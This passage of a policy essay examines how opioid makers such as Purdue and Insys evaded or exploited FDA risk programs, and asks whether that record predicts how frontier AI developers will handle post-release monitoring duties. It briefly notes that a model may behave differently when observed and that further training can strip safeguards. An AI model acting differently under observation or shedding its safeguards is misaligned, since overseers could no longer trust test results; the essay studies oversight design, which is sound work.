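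The software first prompted doctors to record a pain score. If a patient had repeated high scores or chronic pain, it suggested a longer questionnaire and then a treatment plan. The menu of treatments included long-acting opioids among the options, even for patients who had never taken an opioid. Staff at both companies had read CDC guidelines, published four months before the launch, that advised doctors to reserve these drugs for severe, continuous pain in patients who had already been taking short-acting opioids daily for at least a week.

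A month before the launch, a doctor employed by Purdue raised concerns that the project was serving commercial aims. The company responded by changing the analysis plan so that it no longer measured how many patients switched to long-acting opioids or whether prescriptions for Purdue's products rose. The alerts stayed the same, so the problem remained, but the analysis would no longer show it.

The alerts reached 97,000 health care providers in their first five months, more than the REMS courses had trained in five years. Doctors learn much less from an alert than from a course, but they see the alert while deciding what to prescribe. Providers who received the alerts prescribed long-acting opioids at a higher rate than providers who did not, and the prosecutors concluded from this that the alerts led to tens of thousands of additional prescriptions. They did not explain how similar the two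 groups were otherwise, so the size of the effect is less certain than the intention behind the alerts.

### Insys and the fentanyl program

The FDA approved Subsys in January 2012, shortly before the REMS for fast-acting fentanyl took effect. Its maker, Insys, soon started paying doctors to give talks about it. At a trial in Boston, prosecutors presented evidence that many of these talks were shams with little or no real audience, and that executives used the fees to reward doctors for prescribing the drug. Michael Babich, a former chief executive, pleaded guilty and testified against his colleagues. In May 2019 the jury convicted the company's founder, John Kapoor, and four other former executives of racketeering conspiracy.

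A bribed doctor could still follow the program's formal rules. Once the doctor had completed the training, enrolled and signed the forms, the pharmacy's computer check would approve the prescription.

Insurers were a stronger obstacle, because they often refused to pay for Subsys unless the patient had cancer. Insys set up a call centre to get their approval, and its staff misled insurers about patients' diagnoses and previous treatment. Insys did not need this deception to get past the REMS, which never required pharmacists to confirm a cancer diagnosis.

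The Insys jury convicted named executives, whereas the 2020 Purdue plea covered only the company. The jury did not have to decide whether Insys had breached its REMS, but the executives were paying for prescriptions while Insys belonged to a consortium whose stated goal was to limit the drugs to suitable patients. That conduct is closer to evading a REMS than anything Purdue admitted.

### How a detection program can protect the company

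A company that looks for misuse of its product learns which customers are responsible. It can then stop selling to them, or it can keep selling and show regulators that it has a detection program. The two responses can look much the same to outsiders, because both produce training records, reports and committee decisions. Krawiec's account of cosmetic compliance leaves open whether managers know that a program is ineffective, but at Purdue much of the evidence that they knew came from the program's own files.

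Pay that depends on sales volume gives representatives a reason not to report the heaviest prescribers, who matter most to safety. If one doctor writes a third of the prescriptions in a representative's territory, reporting that doctor could cost the representative much of a bonus, while reporting a doctor who rarely prescribes would cost almost nothing.

The Purdue cases only partly fit that explanation. Sales representatives filed many of the reports, and two of them said they no longer wanted to visit the doctor concerned or no longer felt comfortable doing so. Senior reviewers often made the decision to continue the visits. The pressure from sales is easier to see in the requests to remove doctors from the Region Zero list. The civil allegations, which Purdue denied, mention requests in 2012 to reinstate more than 180 mid- to high-volume prescribers. The reviewers could see the sales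 each doctor generated, and the sales staff could ask again after a refusal. The staff responsible for Prescriber-7 asked every year until Purdue agreed.

Treating such records simply as proof of guilt also carries a risk. If Purdue had never set up the program, prosecutors would have found it harder to show what the company knew, so another company might conclude that it is safer not to look. A duty to detect misuse therefore does little good unless the company must also act on what it finds and report it to someone outside the company.

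### Separate reviews of safety and promotion

The FDA also had separate staff reviewing REMS assessments and drug advertising. The REMS reviewers judged whether doctors had learned to prescribe cautiously, but they did not routinely consult the advertising office, now called the Office of Prescription Drug Promotion, which was responsible for checking what manufacturers told those same doctors.

The promotion office noticed a problem with OxyContin's advertising as early as October 1995, when Purdue sent it a draft with a graph of the drug's level in the blood and a claim that it had "fewer 'peaks and valleys'" than immediate-release oxycodone. The office replied that if Purdue wanted to make the comparison, the graph should show both drugs. Purdue said it had deleted the claim. Three years later, according to the agreed statement, Purdue sponsored training in which a pharmacist showed all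 its district sales managers a false graph making much the same comparison. Some sales representatives then used similar graphs with doctors.

The FDA's promotion office mainly saw what companies submitted, so better communication within the agency would not have revealed those graphs. In the drug's early years, Purdue also left promotional videos out of its submissions, according to *Health(care) in the Crisis*. The office's files would not have contained the Region Zero list or the terms of sales bonuses either.

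Consultation could still have helped with the fentanyl program. When the December 2013 survey pointed to off-label prescribing, a REMS reviewer could have asked the promotion office whether any manufacturer was encouraging it. From September 2014, the reviewer could also have used Open Payments, a federal database of drug company payments to doctors, to compare the doctors Insys paid most with the list of enrolled prescribers.

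## Required studies that came late and harm that went unreported

The yearly REMS assessments could not show whether opioids still relieve pain after a year of use, or how many long-term patients become addicted. To answer such questions, the FDA can order studies after approval, called postmarketing requirements. In September 2013 it ordered a set of them on long-term opioid use. The main results did not lead to changes in the drugs' labels until 2025, and by then nobody had completed the trial meant to test whether the drugs keep working.

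### Who runs a required study

The FDA can order a study to assess a known serious risk, follow up signs of one, or look for one that existing data suggest, as McAninch (2025) explained to the agency's outside advisers in *Regulatory Background and the Evolving Opioid Landscape*. The manufacturer designs and pays for the study, and the FDA reviews the protocol, the detailed plan of what the researchers will do. For the opioid studies, the companies also proposed the timelines.

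The law requires a timetable for each study. A company that misses a date without good cause breaks the law, but the FDA decides what counts as good cause, and the drug normally stays on sale while the study is late. The maximum fines are the same as for REMS violations. HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2013) puts them at $250,000 for one violation and $1 million in a single proceeding, or up to $10 million if the violation continues. According to prosecutors, Purdue took in more than four times that $10 million maximum from the prescriptions of one suspect doctor in Ohio.

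### How often companies deliver what the FDA asks for

In 2017 the National Academies concluded that required and promised studies "often are delayed or not completed", despite the powers the FDA had gained ten years earlier. They relied on research published in 2013, so their conclusion is weak evidence of how companies have behaved since.

The Inspector General's 2013 report gives firmer numbers on a related duty, submitting REMS assessments. The Inspector General's staff compared the latest assessment for each of 49 programs with the plan listing the information the FDA wanted. In 23 cases, the company had left out some of that information. One company, for example, did not report how many pharmacies had lost their authorisation for breaking the program's rules. Ten assessments arrived late, by a median of 17 days.

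The FDA had taken no enforcement action over any of this. It could have acted against the late companies, but its assessment plans were not binding, so it had no power to punish a company for omitting what a plan requested. A company that held back an awkward figure might therefore have broken no duty at all. (Seven assessments also lacked an evaluation that the law itself required.)

Based on these assessments, the FDA judged that 7 of the 49 programs were meeting all their goals and 21 were not. It could not tell whether another 17 were, and its reviews of the remaining 4 included no conclusion. Only one of the 19 programs with the stricter measures was meeting all its goals.

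The FDA had its own lapses. Its reviewers recommended notifying only 6 of the 23 companies whose assessments were incomplete. The law also required the agency to evaluate the strict measures of at least one drug every year, but by the end of 2011 it had done this only once. It missed its 60-day review target in 28 of 29 cases, though the median review took 69 days, only nine days over. More worrying, in programs that had been reviewed before, 19 of the 22 deficiencies the FDA found the first time were still there at the next review.

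### The long-term opioid studies

The FDA usually approved opioid painkillers based on 12-week trials that compared the drug with a placebo. Companies followed some patients for up to a year afterwards, but everyone in this phase knowingly took the drug, so there was no comparison group. After approval, many patients took opioids for years. A scientific workshop in May 2012 raised concerns about this, and the FDA then reviewed the literature and concluded that it needed more data.

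In September 2013 the FDA gave the makers of long-acting opioids five requirements, four for observational studies and one for a clinical trial. The companies formed a consortium to meet them. After a public meeting in 2014, the FDA reissued the requirements as eleven in February 2016. Two were for the main observational studies and eight were for supporting studies, mostly to check that the planned measurements worked. For instance, researchers had to confirm that the codes in medical records actually identified overdoses. This was sensible preparation, but four of the eight supporting studies tested measures that the main studies never used.

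Between 2017 and 2021, the first main study recruited patients who were starting long-term opioid treatment and followed each of them for a year. Misuse meant taking the drug for pain but not as directed, and abuse meant taking it for its psychological effect. The table shows the percentage of patients who newly met each definition within 12 months (FDA, 2025).

| Outcome | Patients starting a long-acting opioid | Patients starting long-term use of any strictly controlled opioid |
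|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 22.8 | 21.6 |
| Abuse | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Addiction, standard definition | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| Addiction, adjusted for pain | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The two addiction figures come from the same interviews. The adjusted definition counted most symptoms only if the patient gave a reason other than pain for the related opioid use. This reduced the rate among patients on long-acting opioids by about three-quarters. Several of the FDA's advisers thought the standard definition was more relevant to medical practice, and some worried that the adjusted one missed real addiction.

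The second main study used the records of 220,249 patients who began long-term opioid use between 2006 and 2016. Within five years, about 1.5 percent of patients in three private health plans had an overdose involving opioids, as did 4.1 percent of those in a Medicaid program, which covers people on low incomes. About 17 percent of patients' first overdoses were fatal.

The researchers lost track of roughly 80 percent of the patients during the study, often because the patients changed insurer. To allow for this, they calculated the risk in each period only among patients whose records they could still see. Suppose 1,000 patients start, 10 overdose in the first year, and another 400 then leave. If 6 of the remaining 590 overdose in the second year, a risk of about 1 percent, the method assumes that the 400 who left had the same risk and gives a two-year total of 2 percent. If their risk was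 twice as high, the true total would be 2.4 percent. One adviser thought this kind of error was likely because people who become addicted may be more likely to lose their insurance. On the other hand, some of the overdoses may have involved heroin or illegal fentanyl instead of the prescribed drug.

According to FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2025), the advisers who met that May thought both studies were well done but found little new in them. The estimates broadly matched earlier research, and the interview data were five or six years old, from a time when doctors prescribed differently. Some panel members called the statistical methods outdated.

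Most of the records used in the overdose study already existed when the FDA ordered it, so difficulty finding patients cannot explain why it took so long. Checking the overdose codes and agreeing on a protocol took some of the time, and the FDA was probably responsible for some of the delay too. By April 2023, *Study 3033-11* (2023), a set of slides from the manufacturers' Opioid Postmarketing Requirements Consortium, listed both main requirements as pending fulfilment. The FDA brought the results to its advisers two years later.

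On July 31, 2025, the FDA announced changes to the labels of all opioid painkillers. Companies had to add a summary of the two studies, with their estimates of addiction and overdose, and a stronger warning that higher doses carry more risk. They also had to delete the phrase "extended treatment period", which readers could take to mean that evidence supported using the drugs indefinitely. The new labels limited long-acting opioids to patients with severe, persistent pain that other treatments, including immediate-release opioids, could not control. In its press release, the FDA gave the companies 30 days to submit the new wording.

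### The trial that enrolled 32 patients

The two observational studies measured harm but could not show whether long-term opioid treatment was worth that harm. The clinical trial that the FDA ordered in 2013 was supposed to help answer that question. It was meant to estimate how often at least a year of high-dose treatment causes hyperalgesia, a condition in which opioids make a patient more sensitive to pain, and to assess that risk relative to the drugs' benefit.

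The consortium submitted its first protocol in November 2014 and a final one in January 2016. It planned to randomise 820 patients already on high doses either to continue or to taper off the drug, without telling them which. After 16 months it had randomised 32 by its own count (the FDA reports 29 enrolled), and it abandoned the trial in January 2018. Doctors had by then become more cautious about high doses, and many clinics did not want to take part. Patients feared withdrawal and losing access to opioids after the trial.

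The companies and the FDA spent the next four years on the study's design. The companies first proposed a year-long comparison of long-acting opioids with a placebo, in which patients could also take short-acting opioids as needed. The FDA objected that the patients who stayed to the end might differ between the two groups, and asked the companies to consider an open-label observational study, in which patients know what they are taking. In May 2019 the companies proposed an open-label randomised trial. The FDA objected that the short-acting opioids would blur the comparison, and made a similar objection to a third design in January 2020. The FDA then suggested a fourth approach.

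Under that plan, about 1,100 patients who are dissatisfied with short-acting opioids start on long-acting morphine. Those who tolerate it and get relief continue for a total of 42 weeks. Researchers then randomly assign about 400 of them to stay on morphine or switch gradually to a placebo, and compare how soon pain relief fails in each group over ten weeks. Recruitment should be easier, because every patient gets the drug first and nobody has to give up a treatment they already depend on. Fewer patients should also drop out during the comparison. In eight earlier trials, only about two-thirds of patients completed even 12 weeks.

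This design is weak because it tests the drug only on people it has already helped. If 1,100 patients start and 400 reach the comparison, a good result for those 400 provides little evidence about the other 700. Patients who develop withdrawal symptoms may also guess that they are on the placebo. The FDA acknowledged that every option had serious limitations, and took this one to its advisers in April 2023. In July 2025 it was still describing the trial as a future study.

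### Who was responsible for the delay

The trial's history supports several explanations for its delay. Recruiting patients was hard, and their fears were reasonable. The FDA turned down three designs in two years, each for a defensible scientific reason. The consortium says the agency also changed the main question in November 2019, from hyperalgesia to whether the drugs keep working. The FDA says the purpose never changed, and the original order did mention benefit. But detecting a side effect and measuring lasting pain relief require different trial designs.

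In the SUPPORT Act of 2018, Congress gave the FDA new authority to order studies of whether opioids lose their effect over time. The agency's commissioner still expected the studies to take years, according to Pink Sheet's *Long-Term Opioid Efficacy Studies Will Take Years, Gottlieb Says*.

The companies had little reason to hurry. A finding that opioids stop working after some months would have undercut one of the main uses of their product, while a late study cost them no sales. Neither the FDA's account nor the consortium's contains evidence that the companies sabotaged the trial, and the FDA says it and the companies worked cooperatively, though both had an interest in appearing diligent. On this evidence, the delay served the companies' interests but does not amount to evasion.

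Delay also made the trial harder. When long-acting opioids were new, researchers could have assigned some patients to start them and others not to. By 2016 they had to ask people who had taken high doses for at least a year to risk losing the drugs. In 2025 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the observational studies "long-overdue" and complained that the FDA had still not fully answered its 2012 petition for tighter labels. The FDA could have restricted the labels while it waited for the trial, though that would have risked cutting off patients whom the drugs were helping.

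### What the harder OxyContin tablet achieved

The second set of required studies concerned the harder-to-crush version of OxyContin that Purdue introduced in August 2010. Laboratory tests could show that the tablet resisted crushing, but the FDA also required Purdue to study whether this reduced abuse, addiction, overdose and death in the community.

Evidence on whether the reformulated OxyContin tablet prevented abuse in practice took ten years to reach the FDA's advisers. Pink Sheet's *Does Purdue's Reformulated OxyContin ER Really Deter Abuse?* reports that an advisory meeting planned for about 2015 never took place and that Purdue withdrew an application to claim this benefit. Purdue resubmitted the application more than four years later, and the advisers considered four required studies in September 2020.

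An FDA panel agreed, by 20 votes to 7 with one abstention, that the new tablet had meaningfully reduced snorting, injecting and other non-oral abuse of OxyContin. Only 2 of the 28 members thought it had reduced opioid abuse overall, and only one thought it had reduced overdoses. These counts come from a news report copied on a blog, Awesome Capital's *FDA Panel* (2020), but The Hospitalist (2020) describes the same conclusions.

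The votes are consistent with each other because people can change how they take a drug. Suppose that 100 people abuse OxyContin, 60 by snorting or injecting it and 40 by swallowing it. After the reformulation, 30 snort or inject it and 65 swallow it. Non-oral abuse has halved, but the total has fallen only from 100 to 95. Some of the 5 who gave up OxyContin may have moved to heroin, which would not appear in a study of OxyContin. Snorting and injecting are more dangerous than swallowing, so the reformulation could still have done some good.

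The overdose study, which used insurance claims, did not show that the new tablet lowered the risk of overdose. Purdue replied that overdoses had fallen among patients who were prescribed OxyContin and no other opioid. Bloomberg News' *Reformulated OxyContin's benefit against abuse remains unclear a decade later* (2020) reported that FDA staff accepted this but pointed out that few patients took OxyContin alone. Heroin deaths rose fivefold between 2010 and 2018, to almost 15,000. According to Public Citizen's newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, FDA reviewers thought that overdoses from other opioids might have more than offset any that the new tablet prevented. The reviewers could not say whether the tablet had benefited public health on balance.

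The studies also did not settle whether the reformulated tablet affected addiction, which Pink Sheet's *OxyContin Abuse-Deterrent Postmarketing Data Are In. Now What?* called the "million-dollar" question. Some of this uncertainty was unavoidable because Purdue changed the tablet everywhere at once. Researchers had no region still using the old tablet for comparison, and they had to separate the effect of the change from everything else affecting opioid use.

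Purdue also had data showing that prescriptions from its Region Zero doctors fell sharply after the change, a drop the required studies did not capture. The FDA or the DEA could have used this data to look into those doctors long before 2020, although it would not have shown whether anyone stopped abusing opioids.

### Why a count of reports is not a rate

Required studies address questions that someone has already thought to ask, so the FDA relies largely on adverse event reports to find harms that nobody expects. Companies must report "unexpected" harms within 15 days, but the term generally covers only harms absent from the drug's label. Overdose is a known risk of opioids, so companies can submit most reports of it quarterly for the first three years after approval and annually after that.

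A company also can't report harm it never hears about, and most doctors and patients never report harm. To estimate how much goes unreported, researchers need a separate count of the same harm, for example from hospital records. An estimate made for one drug may be badly wrong for another. A doctor may well report a strange rash after prescribing a new medicine, but may not think to report the death of a patient who had been taking opioids for ten years, or may never learn of it.

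The share of cases that people report can also change over time, so the number of reports can rise while harm falls, or the reverse. Suppose a drug harms 5,000 people in one year and doctors report 2 percent of the cases, or 100. The next year, newspapers cover the problem and doctors report 10 percent. If the drug now harms only 3,000 people, the FDA receives 300 reports, three times as many as before, even though harm has fallen by two-fifths. Better data on how many people take the drug would not fix this, because the FDA would still not know what share of cases people report.

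A few detailed reports of a rare reaction can still be enough to show that a problem exists, and the National Academies note that the FDA has found real risks this way. But a low number of reports is weak evidence of safety.

### What Sentinel can and cannot detect

Sentinel avoids some of these problems because it does not depend on anyone deciding to file a report. Insurers and health systems in this distributed network keep their own records and run the FDA's queries on them. The records show who received a drug and who later needed treatment, so analysts can calculate a rate and compare it with another drug's.

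Sentinel works best for harms that send people to hospital and that doctors record consistently, such as heart attacks. A system like this would have suited the question about Vioxx. The opioid overdose study used the same kinds of records, so its gaps suggest what Sentinel would miss. If a friend reversed an overdose with naloxone and nobody called an ambulance, the study had no record of it. Finding people who died without reaching a hospital required linking the data to a national death index. It was not possible to reliably separate suicides from accidents, or overdoses on prescribed opioids from those on street drugs.

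Addiction is even harder to find in such records because a patient can be addicted for years before a doctor writes it down. Until then, a query will count that person as unharmed. One of the supporting studies tried to identify addiction from medical codes, but the main study of addiction used interviews instead.

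## Whether the comparison with frontier models holds

The opioid record is a guide to AI only if the developers of frontier models are in a similar position to the opioid manufacturers. The argument that they are has four premises:

1. Serious harm from the product appears mainly after release.
2. The seller earns more as use grows.
3. The seller holds most of the evidence of harm.
4. The regulator can attach conditions to the sale.

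The conclusion is that developers will be tempted to evade their duties in the same ways. This is a claim about motive and opportunity, so finding one honest developer would not disprove it. All four premises were roughly true of OxyContin, but some fit frontier models better than others.

### Harm before and after release

Even for opioids, the claim that harm appears after release is only partly true. Doctors knew long before 1995 that opioids could cause addiction and fatal overdoses. After OxyContin went on sale, they learned how often this happened and to whom.

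Some harms from AI are similar. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a proposal for evaluating models throughout their use, lists dependency on a chatbot, the replacement of human company and the loss of skills. These build up over months, so only continuous monitoring after release can detect them. The paper also warns that averages across users can hide them, because longer sessions may be healthy for adults but a sign of unhealthy attachment in adolescents.

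Other harms may surprise everyone. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that drug regulators usually know where to look for harm. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have long experience of measuring that risk. There is no comparable list of known risks for frontier models. As a warning, Carpenter and Ezell cite bank stress tests from before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

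The comparison with opioids works best for harms that accumulate across many users, and it is weaker for some of the most serious risks. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that testers can find out before release whether a model can exploit a software vulnerability, because the attack either works or it doesn't. Harm can also come before release, if someone steals the model or the developer uses it carelessly inside the company. And if a model helped someone make a biological weapon, the first incident report could come too late to be useful.

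### Revenue and use

Purdue earned money on every tablet, and the doctors it had most reason to suspect were often among its best customers. AI developers are usually paid differently. Businesses tend to pay for the amount of text a model processes, while consumers pay a flat monthly fee or nothing. Under a flat fee, someone who talks to a chatbot for eight hours a day costs the developer more than someone who uses it for ten minutes. The developer still gains if the heavy user keeps subscribing, and a dependent user is less likely to cancel.

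Deliberate misuse is less profitable for a model developer than it was for Purdue. A fraudster who uses a model to write scam emails pays about as much as any other customer, so the developer loses little by cutting off a suspected fraudster.

Developers are more tempted to keep a harmful feature when it is popular, and to remove a safeguard when it makes the model worse for everybody. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier models, describes a developer that realises after release that its model would sell better without some of its safety training. Removing that training would affect every customer, so a lot of money could be at stake.

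### What developers can see

Purdue did not see patients take its tablets, so it had to infer misuse from prescription data and its sales representatives' reports. A developer that hosts its own model can keep and search users' conversations with it, unless it has promised customers not to. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling models in use, and finds that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial operation. A developer therefore has less excuse than a drug company had for not knowing how its product is misused.

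A developer can also run experiments that the opioid manufacturers never did. It could apply a new safeguard to a random half of its users and compare the two groups a month later, without recruiting doctors to take part.

Still, records of use don't show whether harm followed. A conversation may show that someone asked about a lethal dose of a drug, but not whether they took it. Reading private conversations is also itself a harm, and Ansari notes that monitoring each query raises sharper privacy problems than monitoring how a company trains a model. Ansari's favourable ratings also assume that the company running the model cooperates, but a regulator worried about evasion can't rely on that.

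Outsiders have less data for checking an AI developer's account than a drug company's. Researchers could test the fentanyl program with Medicare claims, but insurance claims and death certificates do not normally record whether someone had been using a chatbot. Banking regulators have much more information. According to Carpenter and Ezell, American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and regulators see hundreds of indicators for each bank every quarter. Direct testing is also limited, because a model may behave differently when it is being observed. Developers of hosted models therefore hold an even larger share of the evidence than opioid sellers did.

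### Conditions on sale

The claim that the regulator can attach conditions to the sale is the weakest of the four, at least in the United States, where the law has no standing approval step for AI models. In May 2026 the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested releasing future models only once "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The executive order that followed in June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead set up a voluntary review and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". In July the outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said "There will not be an FDA for AI", according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

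A REMS has force because the FDA can refuse to approve the drug without one. An AI developer has no binding duty to comply with a voluntary request, so declining one isn't evasion. Just Security makes a related criticism of the June order, that a voluntary system cannot bind a developer that doesn't want to be bound.

But the government has other ways to stop a model. Within weeks of the order, it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, and the company had to shut them down until it negotiated their return. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls this "a licensing system in disguise". California, New York and Illinois have also passed binding laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*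 (2026).

American governments can impose duties on developers, and sometimes take a model off the market, but no agency grants a permission that a developer would lose by neglecting those duties. This changes how monitoring is likely to fail, because a company has no need to fake compliance if it can openly ignore a duty with few consequences. Evasion becomes more tempting as the duties become more serious, so a stronger law would make the opioid comparison more relevant.

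### No doctor or pharmacist in between

A patient needs a doctor to prescribe an opioid and a pharmacist to dispense it, while anyone can use a chatbot. Carpenter and Ezell list the medical professions among the conditions that make FDA regulation workable, and AI has no equivalent profession.

This takes away less protection than it might seem. Doctors were supposed to be a safeguard, but Purdue was also selling to them. GAO's *OxyContin Abuse and Diversion and Efforts to Address the Problem* (2003) reports that by 2003 nearly half of OxyContin's prescribers were primary care physicians, whom Purdue had encouraged to use it as a first opioid.

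The lack of an intermediary also makes safeguards easier to deploy. The opioid programs depended on persuading hundreds of thousands of doctors to change their habits, and most never took the course. A developer can add a safeguard to a hosted model and reach every user the same day, and it can't blame an intermediary if the safeguard fails.

### Many harms and a changing product

The opioid programs targeted a few harms, mainly addiction, overdose and death, and the FDA still could not tell whether the long-acting program reduced them. A frontier model might contribute to many more, including fraud, discrimination, cyberattacks and bad medical advice. A developer that reports on many kinds of harm can more easily emphasise the ones that are improving.

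The regulated product is also harder to define for AI. The FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. Customers can train an AI model further or connect it to other software, and either change can alter its risks. Carpenter and Ezell's discussion implies that a thousand incident reports about one model may concern dozens of different systems.

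Developers may also replace a model before a regulator finishes reviewing it. Suppose a developer releases a new model every six months, and a fault appears just after the release of model A. On the REMS timetable, the regulator might take eighteen months to review the fault. By then the developer has released models B, C and D, and it can truthfully reply that few people still use A. The regulator has learned something about A, but it doesn't know whether D has the same fault.

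Developers replace frontier models quickly, which makes delay easier. This weakens the case for copying the REMS timetable, but it doesn't make evasion any less likely. Fast replacement also gives developers frequent chances to correct mistakes, whereas the label changes that followed the FDA's 2013 order for long-term opioid studies took twelve years.

### Open-weight models

Merck could withdraw Vioxx, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies. The developer may also earn no money from those copies and have no way to see how people use them. Three of the four premises therefore fail for open models, so the comparison with opioid manufacturers applies mainly to hosted models.

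The remaining controls are limited. Ansari finds that further training can remove the safeguards built into a model, although controls on the platforms that host it may survive. Ziosi and colleagues describe techniques for embedding identifiable patterns in a model's output, which could help investigators trace harm to a particular model. But they say more research is needed on how regulators might use these techniques to assign responsibility.

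Developers could also use open release to avoid a monitoring duty. If the law requires a developer to report only what it can see, publishing the weights leaves it with little to report. Developers have other reasons to publish, such as attracting researchers and customers, so open release is not evidence of evasion.

### Developers that need the next approval

*Certified Safe* gives a reason to expect little evasion if the United States licensed frontier models. The idea comes from Carpenter and Ezell, who observe that drug companies make more profit from new products than from old ones, partly because patents expire. Even a successful company therefore has a strong reason to behave well, because the same agency will decide on its next drug.

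According to *Certified Safe*, the same incentive would apply to AI because rivals overtake the best model every year, so a developer could quickly fall behind if misconduct led to slower or stricter reviews. The paper concludes that "only extraordinary circumstances" would be likely to make a developer attempt evasion. It suggests that Boeing, which misled aviation regulators about the 737 MAX, was less constrained because aircraft makers need approval for new designs less often.

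Purdue looks like another such exception. It depended on one main product, which the FDA had approved in 1995, so it had less to fear from a hostile FDA than a company with twenty drugs in development. If so, Purdue's conduct is weak evidence of how developers who frequently release new models will behave.

But Purdue did need the DEA's permission every year, and it misled the agency anyway. Needing permission gave Purdue a reason to appear compliant, but no reason to comply unless it expected to be caught.

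Companies with more approvals at stake have also misbehaved. Some brand-name drug makers kept citing their REMS to refuse samples to rivals after the FDA had rejected that excuse. *Certified Safe* itself discusses Volkswagen, which needed emissions approval for new cars year after year. The company fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. It gave regulators false explanations until August 2015, when an employee defied instructions and told them the truth.

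The incentive also seems weaker once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose manufacturers had committed to 85 further studies. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of these commitments and submitted another 8 for review. Some of the remaining studies may not have been due yet, and a late study is not evasion. But most of these companies presumably wanted more approvals, and that was not enough to make them finish the studies quickly.

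*Certified Safe* is probably right that the need for future approvals deters misconduct that a regulator is likely to detect and is allowed to punish in later decisions. It is less convincing about misconduct that is hard to detect. The paper calls a company's secret internal use of an unapproved model a serious unsolved problem, and predicts that the temptation will grow as AI becomes more valuable.

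### AI Now's case for learning from the FDA

Calls for FDA-style approval of AI continue. *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, October 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, supports the idea. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) examines more fully what AI policy could take from the agency. It grew out of a meeting of former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists, and takes no position on whether to create an AI regulator.

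AI Now's central lesson is that the FDA has the most power before a drug goes on sale, when the company needs its approval, and much less afterwards. The opioid record and the FDA's experience with medical AI both support this, and they show that the power to approve products does not by itself produce good monitoring. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the FDA's regulation of AI medical devices as the strongest of the systems it compares, but finds the agency's monitoring after sale weaker than its review before sale. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9 percent of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

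The institute also values the FDA for making companies produce knowledge. Drug makers had to find out how their products worked to sell them, and AI developers have no comparable obligation. But under the opioid programs, manufacturers sent the FDA thousands of pages that it could not use to answer its main questions. A similar duty for AI would have to specify which questions developers must answer with their evidence.

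AI Now describes doctors and insurers as a second line of defence, because they can refuse to prescribe or pay for a drug they distrust. With opioids, insurers were sometimes a better safeguard than doctors, which is why Insys worked so hard to deceive them. AI has fewer such gatekeepers, and the buyer may not share the interests of the person affected. For example, an employer that buys a hiring tool does not owe job applicants the kind of duty a doctor owes a patient.

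The institute thinks FDA-style review suits products with a specific use better than the general-purpose models they are built on. For those models, it suggests studying how financial regulators handle systemic risk. It also criticises the FDA for hindering competition, its revolving door with industry, and its reliance on company fees, which gives the industry leverage over the agency's budget.

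### The case against an FDA for AI

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the conditions for FDA-style approval exist yet. They are most concerned that regulators could not enforce rigorous testing and that catastrophic risk has no established indicators. But they don't think these obstacles are permanent. Federal drug regulation began in 1906 with powers to inspect and remove products already on the market, and review before sale came only in the 1930s. AI regulation could develop in the same order, and duties after release would then matter from the start.

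Other critics oppose approval because it would slow the industry down. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now quotes, call licensing a recipe for "technological stagnation". Krishnan objected to needing "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out". Delaying a useful product does deprive people of its benefits, and the opioid cases can't be used to measure that loss for AI.

Requiring approval might also protect the largest developers. AI Now notes that Microsoft lobbied for licensing, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a licensing agency to the Senate. A large company can afford a compliance department that a small one can't. *Certified Safe* calls this burden a "shallow" problem, meaning a readily solvable one, and its scheme would cover only models trained with very large amounts of computing power. But it says such a threshold may become less useful over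 time. If smaller training runs come to produce dangerous models, a regulator would have to lower the threshold, which would bring in smaller companies.

Some brand-name drug makers used REMS restrictions against generic competitors, which gives this worry some support. An established AI developer could use a safety rule in a similar way, for instance by citing it to keep competitors from connecting their products to its model.

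Londoño argues that a vetting agency would invite regulatory capture, political favouritism and legal uncertainty, but thinks the present informal American system may be worse. A formal process would have to give public reasons and allow appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate privately over a decision that followed no published standard.

Some critics therefore prefer alternatives to government approval. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, calls for independent standards and audits. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, discusses a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. These proposals might avoid approval delays, but auditors and self-regulatory bodies would also need evidence that developers hold, and could still receive favourable proxy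 measures, pooled figures and late reports. *The Watchtower Imperative* would accept a non-profit, an auditing firm or another kind of evaluator, provided it does not depend financially on the companies it evaluates.

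## What frontier developers owe after release and how they have complied

As of December 2026, developers of frontier models have binding duties in California and the European Union, and New York's are about to start. These laws mostly require a developer to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. None of them limits how much harm a model may do. No regulator appears to have found a breach of these laws so far, although several states are suing OpenAI under older and broader ones.

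### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its full set of duties applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

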